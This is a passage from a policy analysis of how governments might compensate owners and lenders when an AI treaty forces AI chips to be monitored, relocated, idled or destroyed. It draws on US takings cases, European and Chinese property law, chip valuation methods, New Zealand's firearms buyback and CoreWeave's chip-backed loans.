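The US government has already caused a large loss on AI chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with earlier US export limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the chip there. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion, but it was able to reuse some materials and recorded $4.5 billion for surplus stock and purchase commitments.

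Nvidia, and so its shareholders, bore this cost without compensation from the government. The charge covered parts Nvidia had already committed to buy, so the company could not pass the whole loss back to its suppliers. The charge did not include lost sales. Nvidia said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

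The government reversed course in July, saying it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales. But Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and sales remained very small. Nvidia did sell about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge. A compensation scheme that had paid the full $4.5 billion in April would have needed a way to recover money when Nvidia sold chips to another buyer.

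Nvidia's H20 loss is only a partial guide to consolidation, because the chips were unsold, Nvidia could offer them elsewhere, and it was profitable enough to absorb the charge. Nvidia now has more at stake in chips it has already sold. Horowitz says in a partisan opinion column, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, that Nvidia's accounts list guarantees with a maximum exposure of $118 billion. If consolidation triggered those guarantees, Nvidia could lose money on other companies' chips as well as on its own inventory.

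### Finding the final owners

Research on fossil fuels offers a method for tracing losses to the people behind these companies. In *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2022), Semieniuk, Holden, Mercure and colleagues estimated how much profit each of 43,439 oil and gas production assets would lose if expectations about climate policy changed. They assigned each loss to the company that owned the asset, then followed shareholdings through a network of 1.8 million companies to the ultimate owners.

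The lost profits exceeded $1 trillion in present value. Private investors, overwhelmingly in rich OECD countries, bore most of the risk, much of it through pension funds and financial markets. Tracing the risk to owners, rather than assigning it by the location of the oil and gas fields, considerably increased the share held in OECD countries.

A version for computing would start with a list of sites showing the number, type and age of the chips at each. Epoch AI's satellite work covers part of this, and the declarations required by the MIRI draft would fill many of the gaps. For each site, researchers would need to identify the owners of the chips, the building and the power equipment separately, and estimate the site's income with and without the regime.

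Much of the risk lies in debt and contracts, so besides shareholdings, researchers would need to know who holds each loan, in what order lenders are repaid, which customers must keep paying and who has guaranteed the chips' value. Public records cover listed shares fairly well but private credit poorly. A government could collect much of the missing information by requiring every claimant, as a condition of compensation, to name the lenders, customers and guarantors with a stake in the same chips.

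## Deciding when a government must pay

A company can lose billions of dollars to a new rule without being owed compensation. In the United States, its main protection is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". Courts require a government to pay when it appropriates property, however good its reasons, but usually not when it only restricts what owners may do with their property, even if the loss is just as large.

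In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an appropriation. To keep prices stable, a federal program required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop without charge, 47 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $680,000. The Court ruled that the government must pay when it takes personal property, meaning movable things such as raisins or cars, just as it must when it takes land. It accepted that a limit on production might have cost the growers as much as the seizure, but held that the government's means matter under the Constitution as well as its ends.

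Courts normally judge limits on how owners use their property by a three-part test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal lost its claim after the city refused to let it build an office tower above the terminal. They weigh the rule's economic impact, how far it upsets the expectations the owner had when investing, and the character of the government's action. The test has no fixed threshold, and owners seldom win.

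Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a rule that leaves land with no economic use counts as a taking without any such weighing. Chips may not get this protection, because the Court said owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. The Court was referring to goods whose only productive use is sale, so the owner of a chip that earns rent could argue that the remark does not apply.

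### Chips monitored in place

An owner whose chips stay in place and keep running would have to rely mainly on the *Penn Central* test. Under the middle assumptions, monitoring would cost the model campus $0.8 billion, or about 20 percent of its value. Courts have upheld rules that took away a far larger share of a property's value. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that, according to the owner, cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000.

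Limits on resale would add little to a chip owner's claim for compensation. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), federal law barred traders from selling artifacts that contained eagle feathers, including those they had acquired lawfully before the ban. The Court found no taking because the traders could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge people to see them. Chip owners would be less restricted than those traders, since they could rent out computing capacity and still sell their chips with the inspectorate's approval.

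Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, which might be a separate taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found a taking where a rule made farms let union organizers onto their land, because the rule appropriated the owners' right to keep people out (Jenner & Block, *Supreme Court Won't Be Taking on This Takings Case*). But the Court also indicated that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. Even if chip owners won on this point, they would be paid for the access, which is worth much less than the training work they had lost.

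### Chips moved to another site

Relocation is harder to classify because the owner keeps title and can still use the chips remotely, but no longer possesses them or controls who has physical access to them. In *Horne*, some of the raisins never left private premises, and the Court still found a taking because title and control had passed to a government committee. By that reasoning, who controls the chips after the move matters more than how far they are moved. The order looks like regulation if a private host runs any lawful job the owner sends, but like seizure if a government agency chooses the jobs.

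A government can owe compensation even when it takes control of a business only temporarily. In May 1943 the U.S. government took over the Pewee Coal Company's mines to avert a national strike, and it kept them until October. The Supreme Court had rejected, in an earlier case, the argument that the government's role in running the coal mines was mostly a fiction. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), Justice Black therefore treated the takeover as a taking. The company had lost $36,128.96 during the period but received only $2,241.26, the part of the loss attributable to the government's operation.

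A government might try to avoid payment by making relocation a condition of a license to operate. The US government made a similar argument in *Horne*, saying that growers who disliked the program could sell their grapes for wine instead. The Court replied that selling produce is not a benefit for which the government may demand property in return. It distinguished *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), in which a company had to disclose data to get a permit to sell hazardous chemicals. Lawyers would argue over whether operating a large AI cluster is ordinary commerce, like selling raisins, or a hazardous activity for which the government can attach such conditions to a permit, like selling pesticides.

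### Chips switched off

The closest precedent for idle chips is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), which concerned a wartime order closing gold mines. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close within 60 days, hoping to free equipment and skilled miners for copper and other metals. The order lasted until June 1945. Justice Burton, writing for the Supreme Court, held that it was not a taking because the government had not occupied the mines, used them or taken possession of the equipment. The owners received nothing for almost three years of closure, although the Pewee coal company had received payment for five months of government control.

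The case favors a government that orders owners to power down their chips but leaves the hardware with them. However, gold stays in the ground, so closing a mine delays much of its income, while a chip switched off for the same 32 months would lose more than half of a five-year life. Burton also stressed that the restrictions were temporary and served the war effort. A shutdown meant to last decades would be hard to defend as temporary, and the owner could argue that it left the chips with no economic use.

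### Chips destroyed

Owners forced to destroy their chips would have the best claim to payment, though the law is unsettled. The most relevant recent cases concern bump stocks, devices that let a semiautomatic rifle fire rapidly. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, a federal rule gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them.

Several owners sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government. Judge Loren Smith dismissed their case in 2019. He held that the police power, the government's general authority to protect health and safety, lets it take dangerous property without compensation. His ruling is reprinted in an *Appendix* (2022) to a Supreme Court petition.

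In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), an appeals court upheld the dismissal for a narrower reason. Congress had banned most private possession of machine guns in 1986, before these devices existed, and the owners accepted that the new rule was a valid interpretation of that ban, so they had never had a right to keep the devices. The court left open whether a new ban on possession, or an order to destroy property that was lawful until then, would require payment.

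That reasoning would not defeat the claims of today's chip owners, who bought when no comparable ban existed. Pointing to a broadly worded law on emergencies or exports would not be enough either, since the court emphasized that the machine-gun ban was very specific. But if Congress passed a specific law on AI chips, anyone who bought chips afterward would have a much weaker claim.

The bump-stock owners' position improved in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that the devices were not machine guns and struck down the rule. Smith (2025) then let the revived claim proceed in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. The United States*. He held that an order to destroy or surrender property, backed by criminal penalties, can be a physical taking even if officials seize nothing. By then, the government had withdrawn its police-power defense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas also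 let a takings claim proceed in *Lane v. The United States* (2025).

None of these owners has yet won compensation. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. The United States*, Smith (2026) let similar claims proceed from a manufacturer that says it destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each. He also let it seek payment for patents that the rule had made useless, an argument that AI developers might copy for their own intellectual property. Its claim for the cost of the destruction work could proceed only because the rule was unlawful, so an owner who paid to move or crush chips under a valid law could not make the same claim.

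### Dangerous goods and emergencies

Older cases offer more support for a government that pays nothing. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court allowed Kansas to ban the brewing of beer without compensating a brewer whose building lost most of its value. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), it allowed Virginia to order landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease of apple trees, without compensating them for the living trees. The disease did not harm the cedars' owners, and the state ordered the cutting only to protect other people's orchards.

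Wartime destruction is a separate exception. In December 1941, as Japanese forces approached Manila, the US Army blew up oil terminals there. The government paid for the fuel and equipment that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that it owed nothing more. The Court drew on an old rule that the authorities may destroy some property in a major fire to save the rest. Crushing chips in a sudden crisis might fall under this exception, but a program that gives owners 120 days to comply and then runs for decades would fit it poorly.

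Congress can also write a ban that avoids the compensation problem by exempting what people already own. As Smith notes, the 1986 law did this for machine guns that people already lawfully possessed, partly to avoid a large compensation bill. An AI law could likewise restrict only new chips, but that would defeat the purpose of consolidation if the old chips were powerful enough to train dangerous models.

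### Lost contracts and lost business

Even when a government must pay for property it takes, it usually owes nothing to others who were counting on that property. The Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy steel plate at a favorable price. In October 1917, before any deliveries, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire 1918 production of plate, and Omnia lost its expected profit. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but had not taken the contract by making it impossible to perform.

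An AI developer that rents computing capacity would be in Omnia's position. If the government seized the model campus, it would owe money to the owner of the chips, but probably not to the developer that had planned to train a model there. The developer would need a remedy under its contract or a statute.

Compensation often excludes the owner's lost business too, because moving or closing a business does not normally transfer it to the government. The main exception is when the government temporarily takes over a whole business. When the Army took over a laundry during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim compensation for customers it lost during that time. A government that ran a neocloud for a year could therefore owe more than the rental value of the company's machines.

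### Europe and China

In most of Europe, Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects property, including company property. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes depriving an owner of property from controlling its use. A state that deprives an owner of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, though not always the full market price. When a state controls the use of property, the Court asks whether the rule strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the burden on the owner, and the absence of payment is only one factor.

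Destroying property does not always count as deprivation. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the Court applied the rule on control of use when the authorities destroyed books that British courts had judged obscene. It later rejected a complaint from a British gun distributor in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. United Kingdom* (2000). Britain had paid for the handguns it banned but not for lost business, and the Court did not regard expected future income as property.

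Article 13 of China's constitution lets the state expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest, with compensation. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires the compensation to be "fair and reasonable" for movable property as well as land. Its detailed rules on expropriation concern land and buildings, while a separate article lets the state requisition movable goods in an emergency and return them after use. These provisions do not clearly cover a rule that leaves chips with their owner but limits their use. The Administrative Licensing Law may help some owners, because it provides for compensation when an agency withdraws a valid license after a change in the law. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute as unconstitutional, so owners would depend heavily on the compensation terms in the implementing law.

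No court in these systems has ruled on an order to consolidate AI chips, so the table gives only likely outcomes.

| Fate of the chip | United States | European Convention | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored in place | Probably no payment | Control of use, probably no payment | No clear duty unless an agency withdraws a license |
| Relocated | Uncertain; payment more likely if the state controls the chip | Probably control of use, with moving costs part of the balance | Payment if the order counts as requisition |
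| Idled | Probably nothing for a short ban; uncertain for a permanent one | Control of use, but a long ban without payment might be unfair | No clear duty unless an agency withdraws a license |
| Destroyed | Best claim, unless an exception for danger or emergency applies | Payment normally due, unless the chips count as illicit goods | Payment if the order counts as expropriation |

### Whether an AI treaty would be a safety ban or a taking

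Signing a treaty would not free the US government from the Takings Clause, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights. The government would have to argue that the treaty was the kind of safety measure that requires no payment.

The government's best argument is that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers everyone else. Scher and colleagues propose the limits to prevent human extinction, and the state would not be acquiring the chips for its own projects. The government could say that if Virginia could have healthy trees cut down to save an apple crop, a government can surely stop a use of chips that threatens human life.

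Owners would answer that the chips are not dangerous. A processor that could help train a forbidden model could also be used lawfully to answer customers' questions, and its owner broke no law by buying it. They would add that the whole public should pay for a restriction that benefits everyone, a principle the Supreme Court endorsed in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). *McCutchen* also identified a logical difficulty with the government's position. The Supreme Court has defined "public use" as broadly as the police power, so if every police-power purpose excused payment, it is unclear which takings would still require it.

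A public-health purpose has not protected the government in a recent case either. During the pandemic, a federal health agency stopped landlords from evicting tenants, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the agency had exceeded its authority. A lower court then dismissed the landlords' claim for compensation, but an appeals court revived it in 2024 and refused to rehear the case in 2025 (Jenner & Block, *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium*). The government has since stopped trying to overturn that decision, according to Poist (2025), *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, published by a landlords' association.

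Owners have a stronger argument when the government makes them surrender or destroy chips, and the government has a stronger one when it limits what the chips may compute. A court could therefore treat the same treaty as a taking for some owners and a safety rule for others. This would give the government a reason to choose whichever method requires the least compensation. For the model campus, a two-year shutdown costs $2.5 billion and destruction costs $3.2 billion. These losses are fairly close, but the government might have to pay for the destroyed chips and owe nothing for the idle ones.

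Litigation would also be slow. The bump-stock owners had to give up their devices by March 2019 and were still arguing in June 2026 over whether the government owed them anything. A neocloud with monthly loan payments could fail long before a court decided its claim.

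## Setting a price for surrendered chips

To set compensation, US courts start from fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on when neither has to trade. Single chips sell second-hand, but large working clusters almost never do. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court admitted that applying the willing-buyer test to property that rarely sells involves "at best, a guess by informed persons", and it allowed courts to use other data where property has no market.

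Such guesses can differ widely. Five common methods value the model campus's 100,000 two-year-old chips at anything from $1.4 billion to $4.0 billion.

| Method | Formula | Chips at the model campus |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | Price paid | $4.0bn |
| Book value | Price paid × (1 − age ÷ assumed life) | $2.67bn with a six-year life |
| Replacement cost less depreciation | Today's price of equal computing capacity × (1 − age ÷ assumed life) | $2.0bn, if equal capacity now costs $3.0bn |
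| Resale price | Number of chips × price of a used chip | $1.4bn, if a used chip sells for 35% of its original price |
| Present value of contracted income | Sum of each year's income ÷ (1 + discount rate)^year | $2.98bn for three payments of $1.2bn at 10% |

The lowest figure would not cover the $1.8 billion the owner still owes on the chips, even if the lender received the whole payment.

### Purchase cost and book value

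Purchase cost is the easiest figure to check because it requires only invoices. But it ignores the chips' age and favors owners who overpaid, and US courts do not use it. In *L. Vogelstein & Co., Inc. v. United States* (1923), the government had taken copper for war purposes under a 1916 law from an owner who had been obliged to pay high prices under long-term contracts. The Supreme Court awarded only the market value at the time of the taking. The same rule benefits an owner who bought cheaply, as Google does with its TPUs.

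Book value comes from company accounts, but each company makes its own assumption about how long its equipment will last. For 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing faster progress in AI, while Meta raised its assumption for some equipment to five and a half. At the model campus, book value is $2.40 billion with a five-year life, $2.55 billion with five and a half years and $2.67 billion with six. Tax accounts are no better a guide, because US law now lets companies deduct the full cost of such equipment in the first year, which can leave a nearly new chip with a tax value of zero.

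A scheme based on book value would need to apply the same useful life to every company's chips. Otherwise a company could raise its claim by assuming a longer life in its accounts.

The right write-off period for chips is disputed. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, financial analysts used to criticize any cloud company that wrote its chips off over six years. Before late 2025, most observers expected rents for Nvidia's H100 to drop considerably as its newer Blackwell chips arrived. Demand rose instead, and customers booked all the capacity due to open until August or September 2026. This supports longer write-off periods, although rents during a shortage are weak evidence of what a six-year-old chip will earn once supply catches up.

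### Replacement cost and resale price

Replacement cost starts from what the same computing capacity would cost today. It suits hardware that rarely sells second-hand, such as TPUs, but the result depends on what counts as a replacement. Philpot reports in *Used GPUs for AI* that new H100 prices held steady at $25,000 to $40,000 from mid-2024 into early 2026. If the model campus's chips had held their price equally well, identical replacements would still cost $4.0 billion, and depreciation over a six-year life would again bring the figure to $2.67 billion. The table's $2.0 billion assumes the owner would buy newer chips, which do more work per dollar.

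The method fails when nobody would replace the old equipment. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court considered a 47-year-old tug that its owner had bought from the Coast Guard for $2,875 and repaired for about $5,700. The government requisitioned it seven months after the sale. Officials estimated its replacement cost at $56,000 and its present value at $9,000. The owner claimed $20,000, and a lower court awarded $15,500.

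Resale price comes closest to the legal standard, but using it requires records of real sales, which are scarce. Philpot reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the mid-2024 shortage, more than new ones, before prices fell sharply. Barkr, which has its own data on used-GPU sales, publishes an index that compares prices for the same chip models over time. The index reached a record 118.2 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024. A chip can therefore sell for more than it did two years earlier, even though age reduces its value.

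Much of the published evidence consists of asking prices, which Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, warns do not establish a general discount on used chips. For the A100, the generation before the H100, he found refurbished cards at about $7,800 and an online commenter who put used ones at $2,000 to $4,000. Better data may come from organized trading, such as the marketplace for used H100s and A100s that opened in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026).

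Even good records of small sales would not give the price of 100,000 chips sold together. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that resale prices can collapse when supply grows faster than buyers can absorb it. Its example is Tesla, whose used cars lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year after the company cut the price of new ones. A consolidation order could cause such a glut if many small owners sold their chips rather than moving them.

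### Contracted income

An income valuation needs the customer contract, the running costs and a discount rate that reflects the risk that the customer will not pay. The 10 percent used for the model campus may be too low. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) reports that xAI's $5 billion debt round carried rates of up to 12.5 percent. At 12.5 percent, the three contract payments are worth $2.86 billion rather than $2.98 billion.

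A more serious problem is that the customer's payments cover the whole campus, including the building. In today's money, the building and grid upgrades fall in value from $1.8 billion to $1.1 billion over the contract, so about $0.7 billion of the payments is for them. That leaves about $2.3 billion for the chips.

Owners without a long contract would have to rely on market rents. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100 at $2.82 an hour and the newer B200 at $3.68 in April 2026. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published by a company that rents out H100s, reports individual offers from about $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39. For 100,000 chips running all year, a difference of one dollar an hour comes to $876 million. Over three years, at a 10 percent discount rate, that difference would change the valuation by about $2.2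 billion, almost as much as the chips are worth on the estimate above.

### Why a cluster is worth more than its loose chips

On these assumptions, the model campus's chips are worth about $2.3 billion installed and working but $1.4 billion sold loose. A buyer of loose chips still has to find power and cooling, network the chips, install software and attract customers while the chips age.

The buyer also needs people who can keep the machines running. McNulty puts the failure rate of data-center GPUs at roughly 9 percent a year, based on Meta's report of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, Meta recorded 148 GPU failures and 72 failures of the chips' memory. At the same rate, the model campus would have about 25 failures a day. One faulty chip can crash a job running on thousands of others. McNulty argues that staff have not written down much of what they know about preventing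 this, such as which racks overheat in summer. A cluster could therefore lose value in a move even if every chip arrived intact.

In *Miller*, the Supreme Court said that when an owner has used land as a single unit, courts must value it as one. If the government takes only part of the land, the payment reflects what that part contributed to the whole. Applying this rule to chips would favor the installed value. If inspectors took half of the model campus's chips and the customer needed the full cluster, the owner could claim more than half of the total.

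The government would reply that some of the $0.9 billion difference is lost business, which compensation often excludes. *United States v. Fuller*, a law review article on just compensation, also lists moving costs among the losses that market value leaves out. An owner might recover the value of the connected equipment but nothing for skilled staff or loyal customers. If the chips stayed in place under monitoring, the owner would keep much of this value and have no reason to claim it.

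### Choosing the valuation date

Courts normally value property on the day the government takes it, but by then the plan to take it may already have changed the price. In *Miller*, a dam project in California required the government to reroute a railroad. Congress gave the project final authorization in August 1937, and by the end of the next year a settlement called Boomtown had grown up along one probable route. When the government took some of this land in December 1938, the trial judge told the jury to ignore any increase in value that the project had caused since its authorization. The Supreme Court agreed, because otherwise owners could profit by speculating on what the government would have to pay.

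The rule also protects owners when a project lowers prices. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1970), the Supreme Court explained that a project's own effect on market value should neither increase nor reduce the compensation. Suppose news of treaty talks cut the value of the model campus's chips from $2.3 billion to $1.6 billion before inspectors took them. The owner would still have a claim to $2.3 billion. But customers may leave as soon as they expect a taking, and the *Fuller* article lists the resulting lost rent among the losses that owners usually bear themselves.

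It is hard to say when an AI treaty becomes likely enough to affect prices. Congress authorized the California project on a known date, but rumors of an agreement could move chip prices months before any signature. One solution is to average prices over a period before governments announce that they are negotiating. The scheme would then have to subtract normal depreciation between that period and the day of surrender. On a six-year schedule, the model campus's chips lose about $0.67 billion of book value a year, so an owner who received last year's price after using the chips for another year would be overpaid by roughly that amount.

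### Scarcity that the government creates

A halt to chip production could instead raise chip prices, but the wartime cases suggest that the government need not pay for a shortage it caused. In *Cors*, the lower court had found that the war added $5,000 to the tug's value, partly because harbors were busier and partly because the government itself needed vessels. The Supreme Court ruled that the owner could not claim any increase caused by the government's demand, which it called a "hold-up value, not a fair market value". An advisory board whose rules the Court largely followed had said that a general rise in prices should still count. But the lower court had not separated the two causes of the increase, so the Supreme Court could not calculate the correct payment and reversed the award.

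A scheme for chips would face the same problem. If used H100s doubled in price after a treaty, officials would have to work out how much of the rise came from the limit on new chips and how much from growing demand for AI. Owners would also argue that *Cors* does not apply, because the government would be restricting supply rather than buying, and the Court left open how to treat other situations. They could also point to other private owners who kept their chips as prices rose. An owner who had to surrender identical chips at the old price would bear a loss that those other owners avoided.

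Some owners might ask for even more, arguing that their chips would become valuable again once the restrictions ended. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950). In 1944 the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a company that was holding it until prices rose. The legal maximum price was 6.63 cents a pound, but the company wanted 22 cents. The lower court awarded 15 cents, including an allowance for what the pepper might have fetched after price controls ended. The Supreme Court allowed only the legal maximum, because nobody could know when controls would end or what pepper would then cost. It also did not want to reward owners who had held back essential goods. Chip owners would have a weaker case than the pepper company, because chips lose more value in storage than pepper does.

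The pepper case could also help a government that restricts chips first and takes them later. The government could argue that the limits on use are ordinary regulation, like the price ceiling, and that it owes only the reduced market value. The owner would answer that the limits and the taking belong to one project, so under *Reynolds* courts must ignore the fall in value. The pepper ceiling was also less harsh than a ban on training. Justice Frankfurter, who dissented in part, noted that regulators had set it close to the market price of the time. No court has applied these cases to chips. Under the middle assumptions, limits on use cut income by 20 percent, so about $0.5 billion of the model campus's chip value would depend on which argument a court accepted.

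### New Zealand's price list

Appraising every cluster separately would take years. A government can instead pay from a published price list, as New Zealand did for banned firearms in 2019. Parliament banned most semi-automatic firearms within a month of the Christchurch mosque shootings that March, and the police bought them back between June and December.

The Office of the Auditor-General (2020) reports in *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* that the accounting firm KPMG set a base price for each make and model on the price list, using retail prices, online sales and specialists' valuations. KPMG used market values from just before March 2019 to keep the effects of the ban out of the price. Owners received 95 percent of the base price for a gun in new or near-new condition, 70 percent for a used one and 25 percent for one in poor condition. The New Zealand Gazette's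 *Prohibited Firearms Buy-Back Price List* (2019) gives one AR-15 rifle a base price of NZ$3,000, so its owner received NZ$2,850, NZ$2,100 or NZ$750, depending on its condition.

RNZ's *Banned weapons* reported that the base price was wholesale and excluded the retailer's margin, so the payment would not cover the full cost of a gun. Even so, 78 percent of 438 people surveyed at collection events thought their payment was fair. The survey did not include owners who stayed away.

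The list was quick to produce but incomplete. It grew from 314 firearms in June to 454 in October, as the police learned which firearms people owned. Administration cost up to NZ$35 million, almost twice the original estimate. Expected compensation was about NZ$120 million.

A price list for accelerators could be shorter, because a few companies design most of them. New Zealand's condition grades would be harder to apply to chips. At a base price of $24,000 per chip, the owner of the model campus would receive $2.28 billion if assessors graded all the chips as near-new and $1.68 billion if they graded them all as used. New Zealand defines a near-new gun as one that might never have been fired, but every chip in a working data center has run for thousands of hours. Age and test results would be a better basis for grading chips than appearance.

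A fixed price also suits small owners better than large ones. If the list price were 5 percent too low, an owner of 24 chips with a base price of $25,000 each would lose $30,000, probably less than the cost of a lawsuit. The model campus would lose $120 million and have a strong reason to sue. A scheme could pay small owners the list price and appraise large clusters individually.

### Appeals, fraud and broken chips

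Gun owners in New Zealand who disputed a price could take it to a second assessor, then to the police commander at the event, then to a national operations center, and finally to a District Court judge. Owners of rare or heavily modified guns could pay NZ$138 to have a panel of experts value them. The police eventually raised the payments for 273 items, mostly after reassessing them. The Auditor-General found that the police should have explained more clearly that owners could dispute a price without going to court.

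Appeals don't have to delay the first payment. In *Miller*, the government deposited its own estimate of the land's value with the court, and three co-owners received $850 each before the trial. The jury later awarded them less, and the Supreme Court held that the government could recover the difference. A neocloud could receive most of the estimated value of its chips at once and argue about the rest afterward. The government would need security for repayment, since a failing company might spend the money before a lower final award.

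Any price list also gives people a reason to seek the category that pays most. New Zealand's gun dealers received only what they had paid for their stock, while private owners received something closer to the retail price. About a fifth of dealers handed in personal items at public events before the police closed that route to them, and officials then had to check whether those guns were shop stock. KPMG also had to allow for guns whose parts were worth more separately than together. Chip resellers could try to pass off unsold stock as equipment in use, and owners could strip memory or network cards from a server before surrendering it. Pricing complete servers and deducting for missing parts would reduce the risk of stripping.

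Other owners may prefer to keep their property. A New Zealand man told police in July 2019 that a burglar had taken two registered semi-automatic firearms from his safe. According to NZ Herald, a court later fined him NZ$1,000 and ordered 80 hours of community work for wasting police time. The owner of a small cluster might falsely report a theft to keep the chips, so inspectors would need serial numbers and sales records to check such claims.

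Broken chips need a price too, because the MIRI draft counts them as working until inspectors certify their destruction. New Zealand's lowest grade, which paid 25 percent of the base price, covered guns that were inoperable or had missing parts, according to Newshub's *Gun buyback scheme* (2019). At that rate, a broken chip with a base price of $24,000 would earn its owner $6,000. If broken chips sold for less than that, dealers could buy them and profit from the difference, unless the scheme paid only for chips that the claimant had owned before a cut-off date.

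Inspectors would also have to identify broken chips. If 5,000 dead chips at the model campus passed as near-new, the government would overpay by $84 million. Switching each chip on would not be enough, since some faulty GPUs return wrong answers without crashing. The government could hold back part of the payment until the chips had passed a longer test.

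## Settling loans secured on chips

When a company has borrowed against its chips, its lender has a claim on any money the government pays for them. A scheme therefore has to settle the debt as well as set a price for the chips, preferably before the owner defaults.

### How a chip-backed loan works

CoreWeave pioneered the usual structure, and its *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a $3.1 billion loan in May shows how it works. CoreWeave sets up a separate company to borrow the money. It transfers customer contracts to this company, which also acquires the servers needed to fulfill them. The separation should protect the lenders if the rest of CoreWeave fails.

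The lenders advance the money in stages as the equipment arrives. Before they release funds, the servers must be at or near the data center, and the power must be on in the halls where the servers will run. The site must also have enough power under contract for the full term of the customer contract.

In return, the lenders get first claim on almost everything the borrower owns, including the servers, the customer contracts and the bank accounts. They also have a claim on the shares in the borrower, so after a default they could take over the whole company and leave the servers where they are.

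Customers pay into accounts that the lenders can control. The money left after running costs goes first to interest and repayment. The borrower may pass the rest to CoreWeave only if it is not in default, has made its scheduled payments and holds a minimum cash reserve. According to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an essay by a venture investor, the borrower should finish repaying before the chips become obsolete, so that the lenders never have to sell used chips.

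CoreWeave's first large chip-backed loan, in August 2023, was for $2.3 billion. Data Gravity reports that it cost 11 to 14 percent a year and that the lenders advanced about 70 percent of the hardware's price. Kirkland & Ellis (2024), a law firm that advised on both loans, announced a follow-up loan of $7.5 billion in May 2024. Borrowing has since become much cheaper for CoreWeave when it has a strong customer. SOFR, in the table of its 2026 loans, is a benchmark rate for overnight loans backed by US government debt.

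| Loan | Interest rate | Credit ratings | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, $8.5bn | SOFR + 2.25%, or about 5.9% fixed | A3 and A (low), investment grade | Meta |
| May 2026, $3.1bn | SOFR + 4.50% | Ba2 and BB+, below investment grade | Two large companies rated below investment grade |
| August 2026, $2.6bn | SOFR + 5.50% | Ba2 and BB+, below investment grade | A mixed group on shorter contracts |

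CoreWeave calls the March loan the first investment-grade financing backed by GPUs. The Meta contracts behind it are worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the loan, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Data Gravity attributes the gap in rates between the three loans mainly to the customers and the length of their contracts, since the borrower and the hardware are broadly the same. The essay also reports that a search of the August loan's credit agreement found no mention of "appraisal", "residual value" or "loan-to-value".

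The loans also differ in what CoreWeave itself owes. CoreWeave (2026) guaranteed the March loan only against specified "bad acts" of its own, so the lenders must otherwise rely on the borrower's assets. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes an unconditional guarantee of the May loan. If consolidation made the chips worthless, the March lenders would bear any shortfall, while the May lenders could pursue CoreWeave for it.

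Other borrowers have adapted the structure. Data Gravity describes an arrangement for xAI's Colossus 2 data center in which a separate company raises about $20 billion to buy GPUs and lease them to xAI, and Nvidia invests up to $2 billion. As with the chips leased to Anthropic, compensation paid to the owner would go to the leasing company.

Banks in Asia have also begun to lend against chips. Chuang and Liu report that banks played key roles in about $3.8 billion of recent loans to three companies, including $3.1 billion for Zankore in Indonesia. Many of these deals use customer contracts and chips as security, as CoreWeave's do. Bankers told Chuang and Liu that doubts about the chips' long-term value still limited lending.

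### How consolidation weakens the security

Since the customer contract is the main security, the lenders' position depends mostly on whether the customer must keep paying. A company as rich as Meta could keep paying through a long shutdown. But if its contract excused it from paying after a change in the law, the lenders would have to rely on the chips, which they never expected to sell.

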